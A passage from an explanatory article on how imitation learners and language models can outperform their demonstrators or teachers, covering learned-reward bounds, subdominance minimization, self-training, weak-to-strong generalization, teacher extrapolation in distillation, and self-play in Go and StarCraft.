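The first and last steps switch from one reward to the other, and the middle step holds because no policy beats π̂ under the learned reward. The learner therefore falls short of the best possible return by at most 2e/(1 − γ). If the demonstrator falls short by more than that, the learner outperforms the demonstrator.

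The theorem in the paper doesn't assume that the learner has found the best policy for its learned reward. It treats that reward as a weighted sum of features, where the sizes of the weights sum to at most 1, and adds a term for how far the learner's behavior is from the best behavior:

demonstrator's shortfall > largest difference in any feature total + 2e/(1 − γ).

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99 and the best policy earns 90. If the learned reward is off by at most 0.01, the error term is 2. With a feature difference of 1, the learner earns at least 90 − 2 − 1 = 87, so it is certain to beat a demonstrator who averages 80, but not one who averages 88. If the learned reward is off by up to 0.05, the error term rises to 10 and the learner is guaranteed only 79, so even the weaker demonstrator might beat it.

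Poor demonstrators are easier to beat because the learner's minimum score depends on its own errors, not on the demonstrator's score. But poor demonstrations show less of what good behavior looks like, so the learned reward may be less accurate and the learner's errors larger. In the HalfCheetah experiments, T-REX made its largest relative improvement with the weakest set of demonstrations, but reached its highest score with the strongest set.

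The condition involves the situations each policy reaches, not the actions it takes to get there. According to the paper, it therefore also covers a learner whose body or controls differ from the demonstrator's, such as the robot arm that learned from single-axis joystick demonstrations.

A learner can also beat the demonstrator without meeting the condition. If the learned reward is 0.5 too high in every situation, the error term is 100 and the theorem guarantees nothing, but the best policy is the same as under the true reward.

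A more serious difficulty is that e is the largest error across all situations, including ones nobody recorded. The reward network in the spoon-feeding experiment ranked familiar kinds of runs well but was badly wrong about positions behind the person's head. A small error on the demonstrations is therefore no evidence that e is small.

### Beating every demonstration

The guarantees so far concern the demonstrators' average, which is a low bar when their skill varies widely. In *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) try to beat each demonstration on every measure. They score each measure so that lower is better. If the learner's score is at or below a demonstration's on every measure, its weighted total is too, for any non-negative weights. This holds even if each demonstrator weighed the measures differently.

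Often no single behavior can beat all the demonstrations in this way, so the learner minimizes how far it falls short, which Ziebart and colleagues call the subdominance. For one measure and one demonstration, it is

max(0, α × (learner's cost − demonstration's cost) + 1).

A demonstration adds nothing to the subdominance only when the learner's cost is lower than the demonstration's by at least 1/α, so α controls the margin. Suppose the measure is time in seconds, α is 1 and the learner takes 4 seconds. A demonstration of 3 seconds adds 2 to the subdominance, and one of 4.5 seconds adds 0.5. Demonstrations of 6 and 60 seconds both add nothing, although the 60-second one would greatly raise the average that Abbeel and Ng's learner tries to match. Learning therefore depends mostly on the better demonstrations, without anyone having to identify them.

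Let ξ(w) be the cheapest behavior when the measures have weights w. Training chooses w and the α values to minimize

average over demonstrations of subdominance(ξ(w)) + (λ/2) × ‖α‖²,

where each demonstration's subdominance is either the sum over the measures or the largest one. The last term favors small α values and therefore wide margins. The program computes the cheapest behavior, finds the demonstrations that it doesn't beat by the full margin, raises the weights of the measures responsible, and repeats.

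This is closely related to the game against an imaginary opponent. Ziebart and colleagues prove that, without the 1 in the formula, the summed subdominance is the most the learner could lose to that demonstration under any weights between zero and the α values. In effect, the learner faces a separate opponent for each demonstration instead of one opponent for the average.

In the experiment, 20 people each moved a computer cursor to 300 circular targets. The six measures were the summed squares of position, speed and acceleration, both along the line to the target and across it. On tasks held back for testing, the learned movements beat 78% of the human ones on all six measures.

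Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method that models the demonstrations as nearly optimal, beat 50% of the demonstrations. Removing the slowest movements from its training data raised this to at most 72%. The subdominance method got worse as more slow movements were removed, because the remaining movements no longer represented those in the test.

In cursor pointing, a learner can easily beat people on some of these measures. A computed path can be perfectly straight, with no sideways position, speed or acceleration, and Ziebart and colleagues say the learner trivially beats all the demonstrations on the sideways measures. The harder part is getting close to the target quickly while keeping the speed low. Someone clicking on an icon may care only about reaching it, in which case requiring the learner to win on all six measures is stricter than necessary.

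The method also gives a bound on how well it will do against new demonstrations from the same population. When the objective uses the largest subdominance over the measures, the expected share of new demonstrations that the learner beats is at least

1 − (share of the training demonstrations that it doesn't beat by more than the margin).

If that share is 30 out of 200, the learner should beat at least 85% of new demonstrations on average. We can calculate this number from the demonstrations, unlike the error in a learned reward.

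Computing the optimal behavior requires a model or simulator of the task and is impractical for many problems. In *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) avoid this by training a policy with reinforcement learning to reduce its subdominance directly. They assume that demonstrators do what they find acceptable rather than what is best, and that their standards may change as they improve or get tired. If the learner reaches zero subdominance relative to a demonstration, its behavior meets the demonstrator's standard for that demonstration, even though that standard is unknown.

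In one illustration, a lunar lander comes down closer to the pad and rotates less than the demonstrator's did. This landing is better by any standard that depends only on those two measures. But if the demonstrator also cared about fuel and nobody included it as a measure, the learner could burn far more fuel and still have zero subdominance.

### Seeking novelty

*Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) replaces knowledge of the goal with a general preference for novelty. Its method, ILDE, gives the learner the sum of three rewards as it practices. The first is for imitating the expert, as in GAIL. The second, for curiosity, uses a model trained on the demonstrations to predict what happens next. This reward is the model's prediction error, so it is high when the learner does something the demonstrations don't cover. The third is an exploration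 bonus for reaching situations unlike others in the learner's recent experience.

The researchers tested ILDE on six Atari games. The expert was a program trained on the true scores, and the learner saw only a tenth of what the expert did before losing its first life. ILDE's average score exceeded the expert's in all six games. Removing some of the rewards shows where the improvement came from:

| Rewards used | Games above the expert | Average score relative to the expert |
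|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 1 of 6 | 0.37 |
| Imitation and exploration bonus | 2 of 6 | 0.64 |
| Curiosity | 5 of 6 | 4.87 |
| Curiosity and exploration bonus | 5 of 6 | 4.71 |
| All three | 6 of 6 | 5.33 |

Curiosity matters most, and adding the imitation reward makes little difference. Scores also varied widely between runs. On StarGunner, ILDE averaged 25,361 against the expert's 22,495, but its standard deviation was 38,557, so a single run could easily have scored below the expert.

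Zhao and colleagues also prove that a different, less practical version of ILDE approaches the best trade-off between imitation and novelty. They only conjecture that pursuing this trade-off will lead to better performance than the expert's, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that ILDE will beat the expert.

The ILDE paper acknowledges that its results depend partly on the task's true reward aligning with novelty-seeking. This is plausible in many video games, where a player has to survive and make progress to see anything new. But a robot carrying drinks could find something new by spilling them. ILDE's gains over curiosity alone were less impressive on four simulated robot tasks, and on one walking task the two scored 998 and 997.

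### What the demonstrations cannot settle

Recordings can show how well the demonstrators did on each measure and how many demonstrators the learner beats, but not that a higher score is better or that the list of measures is complete. Syed and Schapire's bad expert crashed on purpose, but a driver who wanted to avoid crashes and steered very badly could have produced the same recordings. A learner that stops crashing does what the bad steerer wanted, which is the opposite of what the driver who crashed on purpose wanted.

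*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* cites proofs that no algorithm can recover the true reward from observed behavior alone, whether or not the demonstrator is optimal. To guarantee that the imitator beats the demonstrator, the paper requires a learned reward that is close to the true one everywhere, which nobody can verify without knowing the true reward. Rankings narrow down the possible rewards, but they rely on a person's judgment or on the assumption that noise makes behavior worse.

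The extra information can also be about the demonstrators instead of the goal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) assumes that each demonstrator comes with a declared limit on how far they fall short of optimal, and rules out any reward under which they would exceed that limit. In the driving example, suppose the expert is at most 1 point short of the best and the only other policies available score (4, 6) and (5, 5). Speed can then have at most half the weight, because otherwise the (5, 5) policy would be more than 1 point ahead. But whoever declares the limit must already know roughly how good the best behavior is, and by what standard.

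## Do language models outperform the teachers they copy?

A large language model first trains on text by millions of people who never took a common test. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on narrower collections of questions and answers. At this stage the teacher is usually another model or an earlier version of the student, so researchers can compare teacher and student on the same test.

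### Copying one's own correct answers

In the simplest method, a model serves as its own demonstrator for filtered cloning. It writes several answers to each question, a program checks them, and the model trains on the correct ones before repeating the cycle. A question that the model never solves therefore adds no training data. Suppose the model solves one question 25% of the time and another 1% of the time. In eight attempts, it has a 90% chance of at least one correct answer to the first question, but only an 8% chance for the second. Training makes it more reliable on questions like the first, and if some of that skill carries over, the next round produces more correct answers to the second.

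When a model fails to solve a question, STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, shows it the right answer, asks for reasoning that leads there, and trains it on that reasoning as if there had been no hint. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, a model with six billion parameters trained this way scored 72.5%, about the same as a fine-tuned GPT-3 roughly thirty times its size. ReST-EM, a later method by Singh and colleagues, uses no hints and did better on mathematics and programming problems than fine-tuning on solutions written by people. *Agent Q* (2024) notes that methods of this kind still tended to do worse than standard reinforcement learning, particularly in reasoning.

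A recent comparison shows the same order. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *A Stronger Teacher Within*, trained four models in several ways, giving each method the same training time. These are average scores on mathematics tests:

| Model | Before | Trained on stronger models' solutions | Trained on its own correct answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 13.6 | 15.1 | 16.1 | 16.2 |
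| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 32.5 | 34.4 | 34.3 | 34.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.1 | 53.7 | 54.6 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.6 | 49.5 | 50.7 | 53.3 |

Every model outperformed the earlier version of itself whose answers it copied. The models' own correct answers were about as useful as solutions by the much larger Llama-3.1-405B and DeepSeek-R1, or slightly more so. The extra information comes from the checker, which separates right answers from wrong ones. But a checker that tests only the final answer also keeps faulty reasoning that happens to end in the right number.

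Developers still use this loop. *CUA-Master* (2026) applies it to models that operate computers. Each round adds newly verified attempts to the data and restarts fine-tuning from the original model, because further training the previous round's model could cause it to drift. When progress levels off, the method switches to reinforcement learning.

### In what sense is filtering reinforcement learning?

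Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, make the connection exact. Let R be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let π_ref be the model that wrote the recorded answers and π the model in training. The success rate of π is the average of R over its own answers, but one can also calculate it from the recorded answers by reweighting them:

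J(π) = average over recorded answers of (π / π_ref) × R.

This requires that π never gives an answer that π_ref could not have written. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) sets out the remaining steps. Any positive number u is at least 1 + ln(u), so

J(π) ≥ average over recorded answers of R × (1 + ln(π) − ln(π_ref)).

Only the term with ln(π) changes during training, and behavioral cloning on the correct answers alone, or filtered cloning, maximizes the average of R × ln(π). Filtered cloning therefore raises a lower bound on the success rate, while reinforcement learning optimizes the success rate directly.

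Suppose there is one correct answer, to which π_ref gives a probability of 25%. At the start of training, the bound is also 25%. When the model gives the correct answer a probability of 50%, the bound is 0.25 × (1 + ln 2), or 42%. When the model is always right, the bound is only 60%. The bound rises as the model improves, but it becomes a worse approximation as the model moves away from its data. That can matter when a network has to trade success on one question against success on another.

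Qin and Springenberg correct for this by weighting each correct answer by π / π_ref. If the weights were exact and always up to date, each training step would follow the slope of the true success rate. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested this method with weights limited to between 0.2 and 1.8 and found that its own method did better. Generating new answers with the current model also makes the bound exact again, which is one reason to repeat the loop. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) adds that training only on correct answers encourages a model to stay close to the source of its data, which limits how much it can improve before it needs new answers.

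The connection looks less favorable when the data has only one expert answer per question. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) shows that fine-tuning then resembles reinforcement learning with a reward for reproducing the expert's answer exactly, divided by the model's probability of giving that answer. An equally good answer in different words gets no reward. The division also puts a very large weight on expert answers that are unlikely under the model. The paper attributes fine-tuned models' poor performance on new questions to this weighting.

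### Learning from a weaker teacher

A student can also outperform a teacher that is clearly less capable. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new questions, with many mistakes. They then fine-tuned a large model on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the large model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

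PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (ceiling − weak teacher's score).

If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half the gap. A value of zero means the student is no better than its teacher.

When GPT-4 was fine-tuned on labels from a GPT-2-level model, it typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks between that model's performance and GPT-4's performance when trained on correct labels. Adding a training term that rewarded confident predictions, even where they contradicted the weaker model's labels, raised this to nearly 80%. But plain fine-tuning recovered only about 10% of the gap when the task was to predict which chatbot reply people would prefer.

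The student's advantage is that it learned a great deal in pretraining, so the weak labels mainly need to show it which task to do. It has more trouble fitting mistakes that follow no pattern it can recognize, so it tends to copy only those that do. Training for too long makes it copy more mistakes. In some experiments, the student's true accuracy began to fall while its agreement with the weak labels was still rising.

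Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur put this into a theorem in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024). For tasks where the error is a squared difference,

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher.

The theorem assumes that the student fits the teacher's labels as well as it can, that it can represent the correct rule, and that if it can represent two rules, it can also represent any mixture of them.

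Suppose a teacher grades four essays that all deserve 8 points out of 10, and gives them 9, 7, 4 and 8. If the student sees no relevant difference between the essays, the best it can do is give each one the teacher's average, 7. The teacher's mean squared error is 4.5 and the student's is 1. The improvement, 3.5, equals the mean squared disagreement between them. The student has removed the teacher's inconsistency, much as the pruned autopilot removed the pilots' slips, but it has copied the teacher's tendency to grade one point too low on average. If the student could represent a rule that matches the inconsistency, such as marking down long essays, it could learn the inconsistency too.

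Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, show that such gains can occur even in two-layer networks, which are far simpler than GPT-4. In these networks, a student with many more units than its teacher can outperform it using only the teacher's labels, as long as training stops early. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, find that students gain more when they and their weak teachers know different things, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If so, future students may have less to gain, because their teachers will increasingly make the same mistakes they would.

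### Going further in the teacher's direction

When reinforcement learning improves a model, comparing the versions before and after shows which choices became more likely and which less likely. A student could copy the improved model, or it could make the same changes but take them slightly further. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) call the second option ExOPD in *Learning beyond Teacher*.

It builds on on-policy distillation, in which the student generates an answer and the teacher computes the probability it would have given each token (a word or piece of a word). Training then moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. The student therefore gets feedback on situations it reaches itself, including those that follow its own mistakes.

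Yang and colleagues show that this is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a particular reward. Let π\* be the teacher and π_ref a reference model, normally the model from which the teacher was made. The reward for a token is ln(π\* / π_ref), which is positive if the teacher is more likely than the reference to choose it. The student maximizes

λ × average reward − (Kullback–Leibler divergence of the student from the reference).

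The solution has the same form as advantage weighting, with the log ratio in place of the advantage:

π ∝ π_ref × (π\* / π_ref)^λ.

At λ = 1, the reference cancels out and the student matches the teacher. Above 1, it overshoots. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the reference gives the right one 40% while the teacher gives it 60%:

| λ | Probability of the right token |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
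| 1 | 60% |
| 1.25 | 65% |
| 2 | 77% |

For λ = 2, the right token gets a weight of 0.4 × (0.6/0.4)² = 0.9 and the wrong one gets 0.6 × (0.4/0.6)² = 0.27. Dividing 0.9 by the sum of the two weights gives the right token a probability of 77%.

This calculation doesn't depend on which token is right. If the teacher's training had raised the probability of a mistake from 40% to 60%, λ = 2 would also raise it to 77%. A mistake that the teacher and the reference make equally often stays as it is, because its reward is zero.

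This differs from lowering the temperature, which strengthens whatever the teacher already prefers. Suppose the right token has risen from 30% in the reference to 45% in the teacher. At temperature zero, a copy of the teacher would always choose the wrong token. With λ = 2, the student chooses the right one 61% of the time, because the method extends the change from reference to teacher. It can correct a mistake the teacher still makes more than half the time, if the teacher was getting better.

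In the main experiment, Yang and colleagues trained one copy of a four-billion-parameter model on mathematics and another on programming, both by reinforcement learning. These specialists then taught the original model, with λ = 1.25:

| Model | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Specialist teacher | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| Student, plain on-policy distillation | 46.5 | 60.8 |
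| Student, ExOPD | 48.0 | 62.1 |
| One student taught by both, ExOPD | 47.7 | 62.0 |

A student trained instead on the two teachers' written answers scored 44.3 and 60.8, below both teachers. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the mathematics teacher's score only to 46.9, so the teachers weren't simply undertrained. The ExOPD student had needed 50 steps of distillation to reach its score.

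The students lead their teachers by only one or two points, and the mathematics score comes from four contests with about 30 problems each. Yang and colleagues chose λ = 1.25 after trying several values on the same tests, although they then kept it fixed for the student with two teachers. Performance sometimes fell at λ = 1.5. They suggest that the student starts to exploit tokens with misleadingly large log ratios, which is the same problem as optimizing a flawed learned reward. The students' answers also became longer.

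With a much larger teacher, the method helped but did not close the gap. The teacher scored 59.7 in mathematics, while the four-billion-parameter student scored 45.3 with ExOPD, 42.6 with plain distillation and 35.1 after training on the teacher's answers. Here the log ratio compares a large model with a small one, so it partly reflects their difference in size rather than what the teacher learned in its last stage of training. In a separate test, using an earlier version of the teacher as the reference improved the results, but developers often don't have that earlier version.

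### Do the gains hold up?

The best independent support comes from Chen and colleagues, who built their teachers out of the students. Their models are mixtures of experts, which contain many small subnetworks but use only a few of them for each token. The researchers made a copy that uses many more. This copy did badly at first, because those subnetworks had never worked together, so they repaired it by distillation from the original and then improved it by reinforcement learning. Finally, they used it to teach the original model, which still activated only a few subnetworks per token:

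| Model | Mathematics: teacher | Plain distillation | ExOPD | Programming: teacher | Plain distillation | ExOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 17.3 | 16.1 | 17.7 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 22.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 35.3 | 34.5 | 36.2 | 34.4 | 34.3 | 35.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 57.2 | 56.7 | 59.3 | 69.6 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 59.7 | 57.5 | 59.8 | 69.5 | 68.6 | 69.1 |

Plain distillation never beat the teacher, and fine-tuning on the teacher's correct answers did slightly worse than plain distillation. ExOPD beat the teacher in seven of eight cases, even though the student used less computation per token. The leads are again small, from 0.1 to 2.1 points, but the pattern across four models is unlikely to be due to chance.

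ExOPD did less well when the teacher was a separate model. Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, tested five teacher-student pairs on mathematics. ExOPD beat plain distillation in four of them, by 1.3 to 4.3 points, but no ExOPD student reached its teacher's average. With a teacher from a different model family, ExOPD lowered the student's score from 50.7 to 44.4.

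Fang and colleagues also found a possible reason. They compared the log probabilities that a student and a teacher gave each token in the same answers. The average difference was 3.5 times as large for style tokens, such as headings and linking phrases, as for mathematical ones. When a student is trained to follow these differences, much of the training therefore goes toward copying the teacher's style. Scaling up the differences would also amplify this effect.

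Their own method sets the size of each change by how far the student has already moved from its pretrained version on that token. It strengthens that movement only where the teacher would move the student in the same direction. With this method, an eight-billion-parameter student averaged 76.1, compared with 73.8 for its 30-billion-parameter teacher and 67.0 for ExOPD. In the other four pairs, the student scored below its teacher. When the researchers removed the teacher's check on direction in one test, the student's answers shrank to a few tokens and it scored zero. So the student that outperformed its teacher did so by strengthening its own tendencies where the teacher agreed, which is quite different from copying.

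### When a stronger model's answers do harm

Copying correct answers from a better model can leave the student worse than before. Kim (2026), in *Compete then Collaborate*, collected programming solutions by Claude, Codex and Grok, kept those that passed hidden tests, and fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter coding model on them. The model's score on 150 basic problems fell from 76.7% to 72.7%, and its score on 68 competition problems fell from 5.9% to 2.9%. Kim then used the same problems for reinforcement learning, rewarding the student for the share of tests its own program passed. This raised the competition score to a peak of 8.8% and a final 7.4%.

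The student solved four of the 68 problems at first, two after fine-tuning, and six at the peak of reinforcement learning. Kim acknowledges that differences of one problem are within the noise, and a difference of two is not much more reliable. The results on the basic problems are more convincing, because fine-tuning on each teacher's solutions separately lowered the score every time, both for this student and for one with 32 billion parameters. But these runs used only 197 training problems and one family of students. Chen and colleagues used 50,000 mathematics problems, and all four of their models improved after fine-tuning on stronger models' solutions. Kim's result therefore shows only that fine-tuning on a small set of teachers' solutions can hurt an already competent student.

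One explanation for reinforcement learning's advantage is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Swamy et al. (2026) argue in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that, when this is true, a learner can pick up a simple rule for judging answers from relatively little data and then has to search only among the policies that score well under that rule.

### Teachers that slip

If a teacher knows what to do but makes random mistakes, the student should aim to do what the teacher would have done without those mistakes. According to Zhang and colleagues' third proposition, a perfect copy of the teacher achieves this for a single decision when run at temperature zero. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* that it becomes much harder in tasks with many steps.

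In their model, the teacher acts correctly with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise follows a noise distribution. A student that clones recorded trajectories may need a number of them proportional to

(1 − η)^−(H + 2),

where H is the number of steps. With a 1% error rate, this factor is 2.8 for a task of 100 steps and about 24,000 for one of 1,000 steps. The reason is that some decisions may come up only after a long run of correct steps. If every slip leads somewhere else, only about one recording in 23,000 reaches the thousandth step without a slip, and the student has almost nothing to copy there.

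A student that can request feedback on its own attempts avoids this. Once it has learned the early steps, it performs them without the teacher's slips, so it reaches the later ones and can get feedback there. About 1% of the replies are still wrong, but the student needs only enough of them to work out the right action despite the errors. The feedback it needs then grows at most with the square of the number of steps.

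Cloning has no such disadvantage when the teacher is noiseless. Sriraman and colleagues cite a result by Foster and colleagues that the number of trajectories needed in that case does not explicitly depend on the task's length, provided that the student can represent the teacher's policy and the total reward stays within a fixed range. This result is more optimistic than the quadratic bounds for behavioral cloning described earlier, which rest on other assumptions.

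The first of these results assume that the student knows how the noise works. If it doesn't, Sriraman and colleagues need the correct teacher to be deterministic and the noise to be spread out. When the error rate is at most α and no wrong action receives more than a share ρ of the errors, they require

α × (1 + ρ) < 1.

The right action then has a probability of at least 1 − α, and each wrong action has a probability of at most αρ, so the right action is always the most likely. The same condition separated scattered errors from tempting ones in the chess example. Asking for more feedback doesn't help with a mistake the teacher makes consistently.

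In the experiments, a small model had to add 31 numbers and report the remainder after division by 7, writing out the intermediate results. The teacher was almost perfect until the researchers gave it a 20% chance of an error at each token and made everything it wrote after an error random. Students trained to copy its recorded outputs learned nothing, and neither did students trained by standard on-policy distillation. Students trained with the new method reached perfect accuracy. The main difference is that the student always writes its most likely token during training, so it doesn't add random errors of its own.

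On school mathematics problems, the noisy teacher was a one-billion-parameter model running at a temperature of 4, where it solved none. One version of the new method taught a smaller student to solve some of the problems, while students trained by cloning and standard distillation solved none. The student's score was a very large improvement on the teacher's, but the teacher's underlying ability was intact, since the same model solved 60% of the problems at a temperature of 1.

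## What does learning from experience add?

A student that only removes its teacher's slips can at best do what the teacher was trying to do. It can go further by practicing, because it then tries actions that nobody recorded and sees what they lead to. The best-known measurement of how much practice adds comes from the board game Go.

### Two ways to learn Go

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. Its networks had learned first from human games and then from games against itself. In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves and learned only by playing itself. For comparison, they trained a network with the same architecture to predict the moves in human games from an online Go server. They then measured how often each network's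 favorite move matched the move a professional had played:

| Trained on | Training time | Professional moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Human games | 3 days | 54.3% |
| Self-play | 3 days | 49.0% |
| Self-play, larger network | 40 days | 51.3% |

The network trained on human games predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero played better than it within 24 hours of training. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours, it beat that version by 100 games to 0.

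The larger AlphaGo Zero later played a tournament against older versions, with five seconds per move:

| Program | Learned from | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Self-play | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games, then self-play | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Human games, then self-play | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | Human games, then self-play | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | Self-play | 3,055 |

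None of the older versions is a pure imitator, so these ratings don't show how strong a program can become from human games alone. AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games, and it lost to Zero by 89 games to 11. Master also relied on handcrafted descriptions of the board, so the human games may not explain the loss.

The direct comparison between the two networks has weaknesses too. According to the paper's text, the human-trained network learned from experts, but a table describes the games as amateur. A network trained on professional games might have played better. The training times also don't reflect a large difference in computation. In three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games at about 0.4 seconds per move. If a game lasts 200 moves, that is roughly 12 years of computing time, spread across many machines in parallel.

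Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) reports that the computer scientist Satinder Singh took the result to suggest that systems based on reinforcement learning "can perform much better than those that rely on human expertise". That is a broad conclusion to draw from Go, which has exact rules and an indisputable winner.

### How a rare move becomes a habit

AlphaGo Zero still contains an imitator. Its network trains to predict moves, much as in behavioral cloning, but the demonstrator is a search that uses the network itself. Before each move, the search runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. At each position, a simulation follows the move with the highest value of

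Q + c × P × √T / (1 + N).

Q is the average evaluation of the positions reached through that move so far, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. P is the probability the network gives the move, N is the number of simulations that have tried it, T is the number that have tried any move from this position, and c is a constant. The second term favors moves to which the network gives a high probability and moves that the search has rarely tried.

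Suppose the network gives a usual move 95% and a rare one 5%. The usual move leads to positions worth 0.1 and the rare one to positions worth 0.6, but the search has no estimate of the rare move's value until it tries that move. With c = 1, the first 30 simulations all follow the usual move and the 31st tries the rare one. If the evaluations stay the same, about 95% of the 1,600 simulations follow the rare move. The network then trains to match these shares, so its probability for the rare move rises from 5% toward 95%, and the next search starts from the improved network.

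The network also trains to predict who won each game, so defeats correct evaluations that were too optimistic. No collection of human games contains these results, because they come from moves that people seldom or never played. A plain clone at temperature zero would not have tried those moves, because it would have played the usual move every time.

If the network assigned a move zero probability, the second term would be zero and the search might never try it. During self-play, AlphaGo Zero therefore mixes random noise into the network's probabilities for the next move, giving the noise a quarter of the weight. Advantage weighting has no similar way to try actions that no demonstrator took.

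Silver and colleagues also found that the program rediscovered several corner sequences that professionals commonly play. After 47 hours, it played one of these most often, but it later played a previously unknown variation more. It was slow to learn ladders, a type of capture that people learn as beginners, so it learned in a different order from people.

The new corner sequence is an example of discovery, which is different from removing errors. A vote among players can find the best move they consider, but not one that none of them would play.

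These gains depend on practice that is quick and accurate. AlphaGo Zero is programmed with the exact rules of Go, so it can simulate any move and score any finished game. It runs 1,600 simulations to choose each move in self-play, whereas a cook has to practice on real pancakes and can't test nearly as many options for each one.

### StarCraft and simplified Atari

DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019) provides a similar comparison in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players act simultaneously and see only part of the map. An agent trained only to imitate human games ranked above 84% of human players. After reinforcement learning against many versions of itself, the final agent ranked above 99.8%. Human data remained important because reinforcement learning started from the imitator and kept the agent from straying too far from human play.

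*AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) tested how much of this improvement is possible without new games. Its best agents used offline reinforcement learning to learn from recorded human games, and they won 90% of their games against the earlier imitator. Knowing who won the recorded games therefore helps a great deal even without practice, though these agents still could not test untried strategies.

*Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) presents a more recent method, DIIQN, which uses recordings to speed up practice. The recordings show the situations that demonstrators went through but not their actions, a setting called implicit imitation. DIIQN practices the game, receives its rewards, and estimates the missing actions from its own experience. If one of its actions changes the game in nearly the same way as a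 recorded step, it treats that action as the one the demonstrator took.

DIIQN then has to decide how much to learn from the demonstrator's action and how much from its own. The demonstrator's action gets the weight

Φ = min(σ(β × (Q_demonstrator − Q_own)) × w, ε),

and the learner's own action gets the rest. The two Q values are the learner's estimates of what each action is worth, and σ turns their difference into a number between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how sharply the weight responds to that difference. The factor w rises from 0 to 1 as the learner trains more on similar situations, and ε is lower when the guess about the demonstrator's action is less reliable.

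Suppose β is 1 and ε is 0.9. Early in training, w is 0.5, and the demonstrator's action seems to be worth 5 while the learner's own seems to be worth 3. The demonstrator's action therefore gets a weight of 0.88 × 0.5 = 0.44. Later, w has reached 1 and the learner has found an action worth 7, so the weight on the demonstrator's action falls to 0.12.

The experiments used five simplified Atari games. After 5 million steps, DIIQN's returns were 24% to 130% higher than those of the same type of learner without demonstrations in four of the games. In the fifth, Freeway, practice alone was enough to find a good policy. On Space Invaders, where the demonstrators scored 95, the result depended on how much they had recorded:

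| Recorded steps | DIIQN's score |
|---|---|
| 15,000 | 115 |
| 30,000 | 170 |
| 100,000 | 186 |

In three of the games, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis also tested methods that imitate the recordings without using the game's rewards. None of these beat the demonstrators.

The demonstrators were easy to beat, however, because they were programs whose training the researchers had deliberately stopped early. Longer practice alone would also have been enough to surpass them. More interestingly, additional recordings of mediocre play helped the learner reach almost twice the demonstrators' score. The recordings gave the learner a starting point for exploration, and its own rewards determined when it stopped copying.

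An extension of the method works even when the learner can't make the demonstrator's moves. The learner searches for a few steps of its own that lead back to the demonstrator's path. In a maze where the learner and demonstrator shared only some of their moves, the learner reached optimal behavior after 43,000 steps, compared with 121,000 for practice alone.

### Smaller gains in reasoning

Practice has added less in recent comparisons of language models. In the mathematics experiments by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning beat training on stronger models' solutions by only 0.5 to 3.8 points. Kim's coding student got worse from copying and better from practice, but on very few problems. One likely reason is that these models, unlike either Go network, had already learned from an enormous amount of human text, so both methods started from a high level.

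In robotics, practice and human corrections made RECAP's robots much more productive, but Amin and colleagues didn't compare them with their human operators.

### Does human data set a limit?

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue that human data can't take a system beyond what humans already know, and that further progress will have to come mainly from systems learning through their own interaction with the world. The earlier AlphaGo Zero paper, on which Silver was lead author, said only that human data may impose a ceiling.

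Silver and Sutton's best argument concerns knowledge that nobody has yet. They point out that a system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits. Sampling from it at a low temperature would not have produced Newton's mechanics, because the writers shared the same errors and none of them had the right answer. People had to test their ideas against the world to find it. The essay also argues that if people reward an action because it looks good to them, rather than because of its results, the learner can't discover a strategy whose value they fail to recognize.

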